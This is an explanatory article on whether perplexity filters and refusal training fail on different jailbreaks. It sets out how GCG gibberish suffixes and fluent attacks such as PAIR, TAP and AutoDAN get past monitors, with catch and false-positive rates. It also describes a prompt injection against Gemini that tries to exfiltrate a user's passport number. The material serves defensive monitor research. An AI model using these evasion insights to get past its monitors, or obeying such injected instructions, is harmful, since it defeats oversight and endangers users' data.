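# Perplexity filters versus fluent jailbreaks as a test of monitor diversity

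## What is being tested, and why are perplexity filters a useful test case?

A perplexity filter is a safety check on the messages that people send to a chatbot. It uses a language model (a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word) to measure how improbable a message is, and raises an alarm if the message is improbable enough. Researchers proposed it in 2023 to counter one attack, in which a computer search finds a string of apparent nonsense that, when pasted after a harmful request, gets the chatbot to answer instead of refusing. The filter catches nearly all of those strings but does poorly against attacks written in ordinary sentences.

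Developers of AI systems increasingly stack several imperfect safeguards, hoping that those built on different principles will fail on different occasions. A perplexity filter and a chatbot's training to refuse are about as different in principle as two safeguards can be, so they provide a small test of this idea: if it is right, these two should do so.

### The policy model and its jailbreaks

The policy model is the language model that answers the user, and the rest of the system is there to guard it. Its developers first train it on a huge body of text, some of it inevitably harmful, and then train it further to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this second step as typical practice before a release. After this refusal training, the model usually responds to a forbidden request with a brief apology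 instead of an answer.

A jailbreak is an input that gets the policy model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompt injections, because the user types the malicious text. In an indirect injection, an outsider plants the text in something the model later reads for the user, such as an email. Some of the evidence on perplexity filters comes from indirect injections and applies only partly to jailbreaks, because the outsider typically wants the user's private data, not forbidden answers.

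*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, cites an analysis in which Wei and colleagues identify two weaknesses in refusal training. The input may be unlike what the model met in training, or the model's safety objectives may conflict with its capabilities. For instance, a model that is good at staying in character may stay in character when it should stop. Both weaknesses matter a good deal for what a perplexity filter can catch.

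### Monitors, sorted by what they read

Refusal training changes the policy model itself, while a monitor is a separate check that can raise an alarm. In the common arrangement, one filter screens the prompt, the policy model answers, and another filter screens the reply. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this arrangement. An attack on the whole system succeeds only if it passes both filters and still produces something harmful.

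Wang and colleagues classify monitors along six dimensions, including the stage at which they act and the technique they use. The most useful question about shared blind spots is what each monitor reads, since a monitor cannot react to anything absent from its input.

A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token that a language model assigns to a text, so predictable prose scores low and scrambled tokens score high. The score depends only on how probable the text is, not on whether it is harmful, so a plainly worded request for something dangerous can score as low as a request for a soup recipe.

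A much larger group of monitors judges a prompt by its meaning. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model fine-tuned on a list of harm categories. SelfDefend has a language model first summarise what the user wants and then decide whether the request is a jailbreak. These monitors can recognise a harmful request in ordinary wording, but Wang and colleagues warn that they may struggle when the attacker hides the request inside harmless-looking text.

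Reading the reply gets around some of that, because a successful jailbreak has to end in harmful output, whatever the prompt looked like. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system with one classifier on the prompt and a second on the reply. The second scores the reply token by token as the policy model writes it, and can cut it off partway. But replies can be disguised too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes attackers who got the policy model to answer in metaphors or replace chemical names with innocuous ones, so that the reply looked innocent on its own. The paper's remedy is a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt.

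Other monitors use the policy model's internal state. Some use its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce each token. The linear probes of Cunningham and colleagues convert a weighted sum of activations into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes very little extra computation because the policy model has already computed the activations. Other monitors use gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its parameters or input. GradSafe pairs the incoming prompt with a compliant response and checks whether the gradients on certain safety-critical parameters resemble those of known unsafe prompts. Both approaches require access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents the model over the internet does not normally have.

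Finally, a monitor can read the whole conversation. Some attacks start with harmless questions and escalate gradually, so that no single message looks alarming. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a monitor that keeps a running total of suspicion. Each turn raises or lowers the total, which never drops below zero, and the chat halts once the total crosses a threshold. This method depends on hostile turns scoring higher, on average, than innocent ones, so an attacker who can split a request into turns that each score as innocent can keep the total from rising.

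The sorting is rough because Llama Guard can process the reply as well as the prompt, and the newer Anthropic classifier is designed to process both.

### Two rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get harmful compliance, as scored by a judge, often another language model. Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Xin and colleagues compute the rate for the bare policy model and report separately how many attacks each filter lets through, whereas Wang and colleagues compute it for the policy model and monitor together. Judges also differ in strictness. Cunningham and colleagues count a reply as harmful only if it meets at least half as many rubric points as an unguarded model's reply would. The choice of policy model can matter more than all of these differences. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the same automated attack, AutoDAN, succeeded 17% of the time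 against Llama-2-7B and 98% of the time against Mistral-7B.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a monitor flags. A catch rate is not informative without it, because a monitor that flags every message catches every attack. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) found in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that their perplexity filters flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. They considered this rate untenable for a filter that blocks whatever it flags. By comparison, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues' later system flagged 0.05% of such traffic.

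These numbers also depend on the choice of harmless inputs. Xin and colleagues match each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. This is a harder test than everyday traffic for any monitor that reacts to a message's topic rather than its intent. The hard cases for a perplexity filter are different. Shi and colleagues point to code, web addresses and mathematics, which are harmless but improbable.

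### Why the suffixes of 2023 are gibberish

Zou and colleagues published the attack that prompted this line of work, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in 2023. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search. The search optimizes only for making the policy model likely to start answering and unlikely to refuse. The attacker needs access to the parameters of at least one model. The program uses gradients from that model to identify promising token changes, tests some of them, keeps the best, and repeats.

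Jain and colleagues tested their defences with this attack, refining 20-token suffixes over 500 steps against two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The budget was 513,000 model evaluations. They estimate that attacks of this type require five or six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable attacks on image classifiers.

The suffixes succeeded 96% of the time on Guanaco and 79% on Vicuna. On models not used in the search, the success rate ranged from 70% on Falcon-Instruct to 12% on MPT-Chat and 4% on ChatGLM. Yi and colleagues report that GCG suffixes also transferred to commercial systems whose parameters the attackers never saw, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

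The search produces gibberish because its objective doesn't reward readable text. Only a tiny fraction of possible 20-token strings read as English, so a search that doesn't account for readability will almost always end on one that doesn't. An attacker who wants a fluent suffix has to add a second term to the objective that rewards fluency, and the search must then satisfy both terms at once.

In 2023 attackers had little reason to make their prompts look normal. Research on image attacks traditionally requires the altered picture to look normal to a person. But no one proofreads the prompts that reach a chatbot, so Jain and colleagues saw little value in making attacks on language models inconspicuous. The perplexity filter exploits this by penalising improbable text, which the attack never required and its inventors had no reason to avoid.

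### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

A fluent jailbreak is written in ordinary language. It may wrap the request in a story, assign the policy model a persona with unusual permissions, pose a hypothetical, or spread the request over several turns. Pratap and colleagues call such prompts semantic and set two conditions. The prompt's perplexity must lie in the range of normal text, and removing any one short stretch must not disarm the prompt, because the attack depends on the meaning of the whole. Only the first condition is relevant to perplexity filters, since the second concerns defences that delete or scramble parts of the prompt.

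It seems better to count the automated attacks PAIR and AutoDAN as fluent, because a perplexity filter scores text the same way whether a person or a program wrote it. In PAIR, a second language model writes the prompts and revises them in light of the replies, and Wang and colleagues describe AutoDAN's output as human-readable. Pratap and colleagues group both attacks with GCG on the grounds that all three leave statistically unusual strings, but the perplexity figure they cite comes from GCG strings alone.

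### What the comparison can show

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the general claim with numbers. In their example, ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and harm occurs only when all ten fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion (0.1^10). If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard. The chance of harm therefore depends on how much the failures overlap. Dung and Mai are discussing methods for training AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors.

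One would expect a perplexity filter and refusal training to miss few of the same attacks, because the filter responds to a prompt's form and refusal training responds mostly to its meaning. (Refusal training can't respond to meaning alone, since a meaningless suffix can switch it off.) The pair is also a cleaner test than most. Two classifiers trained on examples of harmful text could miss the same attack because their training data had the same gap, or because both learned the same mistaken criteria for harm. A perplexity filter uses no criteria for harm, so it can't share that mistake. If a difference in principle were enough to keep two monitors from failing on the same attacks, it should be enough for this pair.

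Against gibberish suffixes, refusal training and the perplexity filter fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A plain harmful request passes the filter, but the model refuses it. Adding a gibberish suffix may get the request past refusal training, but the filter then catches it. Jain and colleagues found that practically no prompt with a suffix passed the filter, while every plain harmful request did. Only the first result is an empirical finding, because they guaranteed the second by setting the threshold at the highest perplexity among those plain requests.

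The two weaknesses of refusal training suggest why perplexity filters catch some jailbreaks and miss others. A gibberish suffix plausibly works because it is unlike the text on which the model learned to refuse, and perplexity roughly measures how unlike familiar text an input is. A role-play prompt exploits the other weakness, the conflict between objectives, and can use wholly familiar language, which gives the filter nothing to detect. Wang and colleagues accordingly regard perplexity detection as limited to GCG-style attacks with unreadable suffixes. Shi and colleagues saw the same split with indirect injections, where their filter worked extremely well against a search method that leaves unreadable tokens but did badly against attacks that a person could read.

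So the overlap depends on the attacks as much as on the safeguards. Of a hundred prompts that all fool the policy model, the filter will stop nearly all if they carry gibberish suffixes but may stop none if they are fluent, even though the filter and the policy model are the same in both cases. An average over some mixture of the two would be a poor guide to how well the safeguards protect, because the attacker chooses the mixture.

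## How does a perplexity filter work, and how well does it catch gibberish?

A language model processes text from left to right and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A perplexity filter calculates the surprise of the token that did come next, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of one in 20 has a surprise of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of one in 8,100 has a surprise of about 9.

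To score a prompt of n tokens, the filter averages the surprise over all of them and takes the exponential:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. The exponential makes the result easier to interpret. A perplexity of 20 means the prompt was as hard to predict, on average, as a series of random draws from 20 equally likely options.

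Either the policy model or a separate model can compute these probabilities. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored every prompt with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, while Jain and colleagues had each guarded model score the prompts it received. Self-scoring adds almost no computation because the policy model already computes these probabilities when it processes the prompt. A separate scorer is useful when the filter's operator can't see the policy model's probabilities.

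Suppose a harmful request has 10 tokens and averages 3 nats of surprise per token. Its perplexity is e³, or about 20. Now append a 20-token gibberish suffix that averages 9 nats per token. The total surprise is 30 + 180 = 210 nats over 30 tokens, so the average rises to 7 nats and the perplexity to about 1,100. Any threshold between 20 and 1,100 separates the two prompts.

### Long prompts and the windowed filter

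The same suffix is much harder to detect at the end of a long prompt. If it follows 500 tokens of fluent text at 2.5 nats each, the total is 1,250 + 180 = 1,430 nats over 520 tokens. The suffix makes up less than 4% of the text, so the average is 2.75 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 16. This is lower than the perplexity of the bare 10-token request, so no threshold on whole-prompt perplexity could flag the long attack without also flagging the short request.

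A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately. Jain and colleagues split the prompt into contiguous ten-token chunks, compute the perplexity of each, and flag the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold. In the example, a chunk inside the suffix still averages 9 nats per token and has a perplexity of about 8,100, however much fluent text comes before it.

A wide window brings back some of the dilution. For example, a 40-token window that contains the whole suffix and 20 fluent tokens averages 5.75 nats per token, a perplexity of only about 310. A one-token window, however, reacts to every rare name or typo.

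Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compared window widths of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens on six open models. The widest window did consistently worse, which they attribute to the same averaging of suffix and ordinary text. The best width was one token for two of the models, ten for three, and fifteen for one.

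Their benchmark also isolates the benefit of windows. They chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of fluent machine-made attacks, so that the whole-prompt score could not tell the two apart. They then measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. The whole-prompt filter got between 0.46 and 0.51, and the best windowed filter for each model got between 0.77 and 0.91. So prompts with similar averages can differ in how improbable their worst stretch is. These figures probably understate how well windows do against gibberish, since only 200 of the 1,012 attacks came from GCG and most of the rest came from programs that also optimize for fluency.

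Some methods score pieces of a prompt with less computation. According to *Broken-Token* (2025), Boreiko and colleagues replaced the neural network with a look-up table for short sequences of tokens. *Broken-Token* itself proposes counting characters per token, which requires no language model. A tokenizer gives a string its own token only if the string is common, so encoded or encrypted text breaks into many short tokens. This method is aimed at ciphers, but like a perplexity filter, it relies on the text being unlike ordinary writing.

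### Catch rates on GCG suffixes

The first tests date from 2023. Alon and Kamfonas ran the published GCG code against Vicuna-7B for 50 hours on one graphics processor and obtained 1,407 prompts, built from 67 harmful requests. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000.

A small cluster of prompts scored below 18. They still contained the placeholder that the search starts from, a row of exclamation marks. Perplexity measures how predictable text is, which is not quite the same as whether it makes sense. The row is as meaningless as a finished suffix but very easy to predict, so the filter can't detect it. This didn't matter here, because the placeholders failed as attacks and every prompt with a real suffix scored above 200.

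For comparison, the authors scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Most scored well below the attacks, but some scored ten times higher. A single threshold therefore had to trade missed attacks against false alarms. To weigh the two, they used the F2 score, which penalizes a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5 × catches / (5 × catches + 4 × misses + false alarms)

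The best single threshold was a perplexity of about 1,000, with an F2 of 87.2% on the test set.

Prompt length was a very useful second feature. An attack with a suffix can't be very short, because it contains a complete request followed by the suffix, whereas many of the harmless prompts with enormous perplexities were only a few words long. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier (an ensemble of small decision trees) on perplexity and length together, and F2 rose to 94.2%.

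On the test set, this classifier caught 355 machine-made attacks and missed 4. The paper's text attributes all the misses to human-written prompts, but its results table lists these four. With the human-written prompts excluded, F2 was 99.1%. Given the catches and misses, an F2 of 94.2% implies only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts.

The classifier missed all 23 of the human-written jailbreaks in the test set. They came from a public collection of 79 prompts whose contributors claimed to have broken GPT-4's refusal training. The classifier was trained on about half of that collection, but it used only two numbers to judge each prompt, and on both the human-written jailbreaks were similar to ordinary prompts.

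Alon and Kamfonas labelled prompts by their intent, without requiring that each one get a harmful answer. The 355 catches and 23 misses are therefore attempted attacks, and some may have failed against the policy model.

Jain and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method. They set their threshold using only the most improbable request in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so they needed no attack data. For the windowed filter, they used the most improbable ten-token window in the same set. Across five models, the windowed filter caught every GCG prompt. The plain filter let through 1% on ChatGLM and none on the other four.

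These pass rates also include suffixes that failed as jailbreaks, which made up 96% of the suffixes on ChatGLM. This hardly matters here because almost no suffixes passed. It would be a serious problem if more had passed, since the filter might then be catching the failures and missing the successes.

A more important reservation is that both papers attached suffixes to short requests. The suffix then makes up a large part of the prompt, as in the first worked example, so averaging over the whole prompt works about as well as it can. This is probably why windows improved the catch rate by at most one percentage point in Jain and colleagues' test. Windows help more when the prompt is long or when the attacker also optimizes the suffix for low perplexity.

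Within these limits, the result is well supported. Two groups used different scoring models and set the threshold differently, and both caught about 99% or more of the GCG prompts. Even Pratap and colleagues, whose audit is largely about what such filters miss, accept that the method works against the attacks it was designed for.

### Harmless text that scores high

The false-positive rates are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues ran their filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection for comparing chatbots. The table shows the percentage of these instructions that each filter flagged, rounded to whole numbers.

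| Scoring model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11% | 15% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 3% | 4% |
| Guanaco | 6% | 16% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 2% |
| MPT-Chat | 8% | 7% |
| Average | 6% | 9% |

The windowed filter was worse on average, probably because it flags a text if even one window is odd, and longer texts have more windows. The AdvBench requests used to set the threshold are short, so each provided only a few windows for measuring how odd normal text can get. With the same rule for setting the threshold and the same instructions, the windowed filter flagged 2% of the instructions on one model and 16% on another, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one scoring model will hold for the next.

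These rates seem at first to conflict with those of Alon and Kamfonas. Without the human-written prompts, their simple threshold of 1,000 has an F2 score of 91.6%, which implies at most about 165 false alarms, even if it caught every GCG prompt in the test set. That is 0.6% of the harmless prompts, about a tenth of the average rate that Jain and colleagues found for the plain filter.

The threshold is the most likely explanation. AdvBench consists of clear, grammatical English, so its highest-perplexity request probably scores well below 1,000, and a filter that uses that score as its threshold will flag anything slightly unusual. The harmless prompts also differed. Alon and Kamfonas included thousands of questions that each came with a full passage of text, and long fluent passages keep a prompt's perplexity low.

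Alon and Kamfonas nevertheless concluded that a plain threshold is inadequate because it raises too many false alarms. This seems right, because attacks are rare in real traffic. If 100 of every 100,000 messages carry a gibberish suffix, a filter that catches all of them and flags 9% of the rest would raise about 9,000 false alarms, or 90 for every real attack. If it flagged only 0.6% of the rest, it would still raise about six false alarms for every real attack.

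Very short messages are the most common source of extreme scores. The model has no context for predicting the first token and little for the next few. In a long prompt these early tokens have little effect on the average, but in a five-token message they determine the score. If the five tokens carry 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 nats, the average is 8 and the perplexity is about 3,000, well above the 1,100 of the attack in the first example. Some one-word messages in Alon and Kamfonas's data, such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", had no perplexity value, presumably because there was no second token to predict.

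Such messages make sense as replies. "Yes" is a very predictable answer to a question, but a filter that scores each message in isolation doesn't have the question. Scoring each message as a continuation of the conversation should remove many of these false alarms, although neither paper tested this.

Besides code and mathematics, misspelled words, unusual symbols and languages other than English raised the score. Some of this depends on the scoring model. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, so it assigns a low probability to a well-formed question in Finnish or Thai, and a filter that relies on it would treat speakers of those languages worse than English speakers. A scoring model with broader training data should do better. No model will help with text that is unpredictable by design, such as an order number or the random part of a web address, because a filter that measures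 predictability will always give it a high score.

The practical effect of these rates depends on what happens after an alarm. Jain and colleagues suggest that the filter could still be valuable if flagged prompts go on to other defences instead of being discarded. It could also help moderators identify users who repeatedly send suspicious prompts. Even then, false alarms limit how many monitors a developer can combine.

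### Finding where the suffix begins

A filter that locates the suspicious text allows a milder response than blocking the whole message, such as removing the suffix or showing a moderator the flagged text. To do this, the filter has to classify individual tokens. A token's probability alone is a poor guide, because ordinary sentences contain improbable tokens and gibberish suffixes contain some probable ones.

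Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, solve this by using the neighbouring tokens. Their method considers two possible origins for each token. It may come from ordinary language, in which case the scoring model's probability p₀ applies. Or it may belong to a suffix, which the method treats as a random draw from all printable tokens, each with the same probability p₁. The method then labels every token 0 (ordinary) or 1 (suffix) so as to minimize

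−Σ [(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the label of the i-th token. The first sum measures how badly the labels fit the text. The second adds a penalty λ whenever the label changes from one token to the next, and μ makes the method more or less ready to label tokens as part of a suffix.

The penalty λ, which is 20 by default, helps the method distinguish a suffix from a rare word. Leaving μ aside, a single odd word in the middle of a sentence gets the suffix label only if that improves the fit by more than 40 nats, because the label has to change both before and after the word. A 20-token suffix at the end of a prompt needs only one change, so an improvement of slightly more than 1 nat per token is enough. If λ is zero, the method labels each token independently. If λ is very large, the whole prompt gets a single label, and the method becomes a plain perplexity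 filter.

Hu and colleagues tested this method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and on requests without them. With the smallest version of GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary processor in less than a gigabyte of memory, the method classified every prompt correctly. It found 98% of the suffix tokens, and about 89% of the tokens it labelled as suffix were correctly labelled. Larger models located the suffix almost perfectly. With Llama 2 as the scorer and λ and μ tuned for it, both figures exceeded 99%.

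The first token of a prompt often caused false alarms, for the same reason that short messages score high, so the authors exclude it from the calculation. Their harmless examples were all plain English requests, with no code, foreign languages or one-word replies. The perfect score therefore shows that the method can tell a suffix from clean English, but it doesn't show how often the method would raise false alarms on real traffic.

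Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for the point where the text changes character, using entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of each token before that token is read. Their detector computes the mean and spread of entropy over the system prompt, the fixed instructions a developer places before every conversation. For each token of the user's message, it adds the standardized deviation from that baseline to a running total that can't fall below zero. This is the CUSUM test, which Page published in 1954 for detecting lasting shifts in a series of measurements. An isolated odd word raises the total only briefly, while a sustained shift pushes it over the threshold. The detector then marks the start of the suffix at the last point where the total was zero.

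On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of this detector's alarms fell entirely inside a suffix, and the rest were on harmless prompts. For windowed filters, that share ranged from 17% to 46%, depending on the window width. Many of their other alarms came from windows that straddled the start of the suffix, and 34% to 45% were on harmless prompts.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the running total and little from the choice of entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same total to ordinary surprise, the AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for entropy. One-token windows over the same surprise values reached 0.78. So the token probabilities contain evidence of a suffix that a simple perplexity filter doesn't use.

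It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain in practice. A further test used some families of attack to set the threshold and a different family to measure performance. With the standard settings, the running total did no better than the best windowed filter. A developer facing a new kind of attack likewise has to choose a threshold before seeing any examples of it.

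## Why do fluent jailbreaks pass a perplexity filter?

A perplexity filter must let ordinary messages through, so its threshold has to be higher than the perplexity of most ordinary prose. A jailbreak written in ordinary prose therefore passes too. However, some programs that produce readable jailbreaks leave short improbable stretches in them, and whether a filter catches these depends on its design.

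### Role-play prompts by human authors

People who write jailbreaks by hand often take several paragraphs to introduce a character, describe a fictional setting or set out the rules of a game, and they put the harmful request somewhere inside. Language models are trained on huge amounts of fiction, game instructions and forum posts, so they predict this kind of writing well.

Even the strange parts of a fluent jailbreak become predictable once they are repeated. Suppose a prompt invents a name for the character and uses it ten times. The first use might carry 12 nats of surprise, but the name is then in the scoring model's context, so the other nine uses might carry only 1 nat each. The average is 2.1 nats, below the 2.5 nats of the fluent text in the earlier examples. Popular jailbreaks have also circulated on public websites, and a scoring model trained on them would probably give them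 even lower scores.

Wang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 1,000 jailbreaks that people had shared online. The filter scored each prompt as a whole with Llama-2-7B and let all 1,000 through. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier also missed all 23 of the human-written jailbreaks it was tested on. Most of the 1,000 shared jailbreaks were weak attacks, since only 8% got a harmful answer from the policy model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the filter also let through every prompt from X-Teaming, a stronger attack in which cooperating language models steer a conversation over several turns. X-Teaming succeeded in more than 90% of attempts.

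### Prompts by an attacking language model

PAIR and TAP both use a language model to write jailbreak prompts. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR by developing several drafts in parallel and dropping the unpromising ones. Both produce readable, rather wordy prompts that typically surround the harmful request with an invented justification or scenario.

A second language model tends to find such text probable, because both models learned from similar data. The average surprise per token has two parts:

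average surprise = H(q) + D(q‖p)

Here q is the model that writes the text and p is the model that scores it. H(q), the writer's entropy, is the average surprise of the writer's output under its own predictions. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise because the scorer's predictions differ from the writer's. If the two models are identical, D is zero.

Both H and D are usually small. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, which keeps D low, and chat models tend to choose likely words, which keeps H low. If H is 1.5 nats and D is 0.5, the text has a perplexity of e², or about 7. An honest question written by a person may well score higher than a machine-written jailbreak, because people make typos, use private abbreviations and change the subject.

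GCG's search for a working prompt pushes the text away from ordinary language because it can put any token at any position. PAIR and TAP have much less room for this because a language model writes their drafts. For example, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with at most 60 drafts per request in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Each draft is something the writing model was reasonably likely to produce, and the best of 60 is very unlikely to be a kind of text that the model produces once in a million drafts.

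Filters with lenient thresholds do very little against these attacks. Wang and colleagues' filter passed every TAP prompt. Boreiko and colleagues' filter instead scores each eight-token window using a table of how often one token follows another. It changed PAIR's success rate on only one of ten policy models, lowering it from 19% to 18% on Vicuna-13B.

### Readable and unreadable attacks on Gemini

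Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared readable and unreadable attacks on early versions of Gemini 1.5. They used indirect prompt injections, in which an email that Gemini retrieved for the user contained instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Three programs generated the instructions. Beam Search produces a readable request followed by unrelated tokens. TAP and a similar program called Actor Critic use a language model to write the whole text, so all of it is readable.

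The filter scored only the retrieved email, so the rest of the conversation didn't dilute the score. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless emails, it caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the Actor Critic attacks on either model and none of the TAP attacks on Pro. Shi and colleagues had expected these misses because the readable attacks contain no significant spikes in perplexity. The result also fits the argument about two models with similar training data, but it is only indirect evidence because it is a count of flagged attacks rather than a measurement of their perplexity.

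These percentages probably come from very few attacks, because 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16, and in a later experiment each program produced fewer than 20 texts. The rates for Beam Search also varied with the set-up. The filter caught 90% of the texts when the researchers used Beam Search to find them on Gemma 2, an open model, and then used them against Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers compared window widths, 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% with no false positives and about 90% with a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

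Even so, the filter did worse than the roughly 99% that other groups reported for GCG suffixes on short requests. One likely reason is that the readable request before the tail lowers any average taken over the whole email. The harmless examples may be another reason. They were spam emails, which often contain odd spellings and long links, so a threshold that lets 99% of them through must also let through a lot of strange text.

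In a later test on Gemini 2.0, Beam Search had a success rate of 97.8% with the filter and 98.6% without it. The threshold again allowed 1% false alarms, but the researchers now reported the success rate of the best text from each program. The filter could still have had a high catch rate, because an attacker with a dozen texts needs only one that passes, and that text will pass every time because the filter always gives it the same score.

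With the filter in place, TAP's best text succeeded 99.8% of the time. Actor Critic's best text succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 96.8% in the test without a filter, so the filter may have caught some readable texts too. Code is a possible cause, because the Actor Critic example that Shi and colleagues published contains a line of code, and code tends to have higher perplexity than prose. But the two tests gave the program different numbers of attempts, which may explain the drop instead.

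### Generators of readable suffixes

AdvPrompter moves the search for jailbreaks into training. It is a language model fine-tuned to turn harmful requests into jailbreaks by adding readable text. The added text looks like a natural continuation of the request, such as a stated purpose or a preferred format for the answer. A scoring model assigns this text a high probability because AdvPrompter generated it as a continuation of the request, much as the scoring model predicts the next token.

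The fine-tuning should make the text somewhat less ordinary because it moves the writer away from the language that both models originally learned. This increases D in the formula by an amount that depends on how strongly the training rewards success relative to readability.

The best available evidence comes from similar attacks such as BEAST, which also builds its suffix from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. Boreiko and colleagues' filter reduced BEAST's average success rate from 10% to 9%, with the largest drop on Vicuna-13B, from 32% to 26%. So a small share of these readable suffixes contained a window odd enough to trigger even a lenient filter. The windowed tests by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, in which most attacks came from programs that optimize for fluency, support the same conclusion.

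### Does AutoDAN pass?

AutoDAN starts with human-written jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. It recombines and rewords passages, then keeps the variants that make the policy model more likely to comply. This produces a long role-play prompt that is mostly readable but may contain transitions and word choices that no single author would have made.

AutoDAN has a reputation for passing perplexity filters. Liu and colleagues introduced AutoDAN and reported that its prompts had lower average perplexity than those of earlier automated attacks. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the filter passed all the AutoDAN prompts, which is consistent with that reputation. But only 2% of those prompts worked against the policy model, so the test provides little information about whether successful AutoDAN prompts pass the filter.

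*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) found that a filter with sliding ten-token windows stopped every successful AutoDAN prompt on the eight policy models, out of 13, where AutoDAN had worked without the filter. Boreiko and colleagues found a smaller effect: AutoDAN's average success rate fell from 22% to 16%, and on the three models where it worked best, the filter stopped between 22% and 37% of the successful attacks.

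The table shows the attack success rate without and with each filter, averaged over the policy models in each test. The policy models and judges differ between tests, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison of starting rates.

| Filter | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, Llama-2-7B (Wang and colleagues) | 13% → 10% | 2% → 2% | not tested | 13% → 14% |
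| Eight-token windows, token-pair table (Boreiko and colleagues) | 28% → 1% | 22% → 16% | 14% → 13% | not tested |
| Ten-token windows, Llama-3-8B-RR (Mura and colleagues) | 31% → 0% | 29% → 0% | 47% → 15% | 56% → 14% |

The 1% for GCG in the middle row is the average of the ten results for individual models. Boreiko and colleagues' table lists 9%, which is the sum of those results. TAP writes new prompts in each run, so its success rate varies a little by chance, and its slight rise in the top row doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker.

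### Why the filters disagree

Averaging explains much of the difference between the whole-prompt filter and the windowed ones. Fluent text lowers a long prompt's average perplexity, so the whole-prompt filter can miss an awkward stretch in an AutoDAN prompt, or a gibberish suffix, that a windowed filter can still find. The benefit of windows is clearest with PRS, an attack that puts a gibberish suffix inside a long readable template. Boreiko and colleagues' windowed filter reduced PRS's average success rate from 89% to zero.

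Window size matters much less between the two windowed filters, because eight and ten tokens are nearly the same. The number of windows could matter more, since it grows with the length of the prompt. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that 0.5% of harmless 30-token prompts, each made up of three separate ten-token windows, trigger a false alarm. If the windows are independent, each has about a one in 600 chance of exceeding the threshold. A harmless 800-token prompt has 80 such windows and would trigger a false alarm about 12% of the time.

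So a strict windowed filter may catch some AutoDAN prompts because they are long. Length alone can't plausibly explain a success rate of zero, so many of the prompts must also have contained passages that were unusual for normal prose. AutoDAN's starting material may be partly responsible. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the attack relies on ready-made prompts, and an unusual phrase in one of these can remain in every prompt derived from it.

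The thresholds also differ a great deal. Wang and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and their filter passed 62% of GCG prompts. Jain and colleagues had applied the same rule to AdvBench, and their filter passed almost none. The rule is fragile because one oddly worded request determines the threshold. Wang and colleagues' threshold was evidently lenient, as their filter also had the lowest false-positive rate of the 13 guardrail set-ups they compared, on harmless prompts that look harmful.

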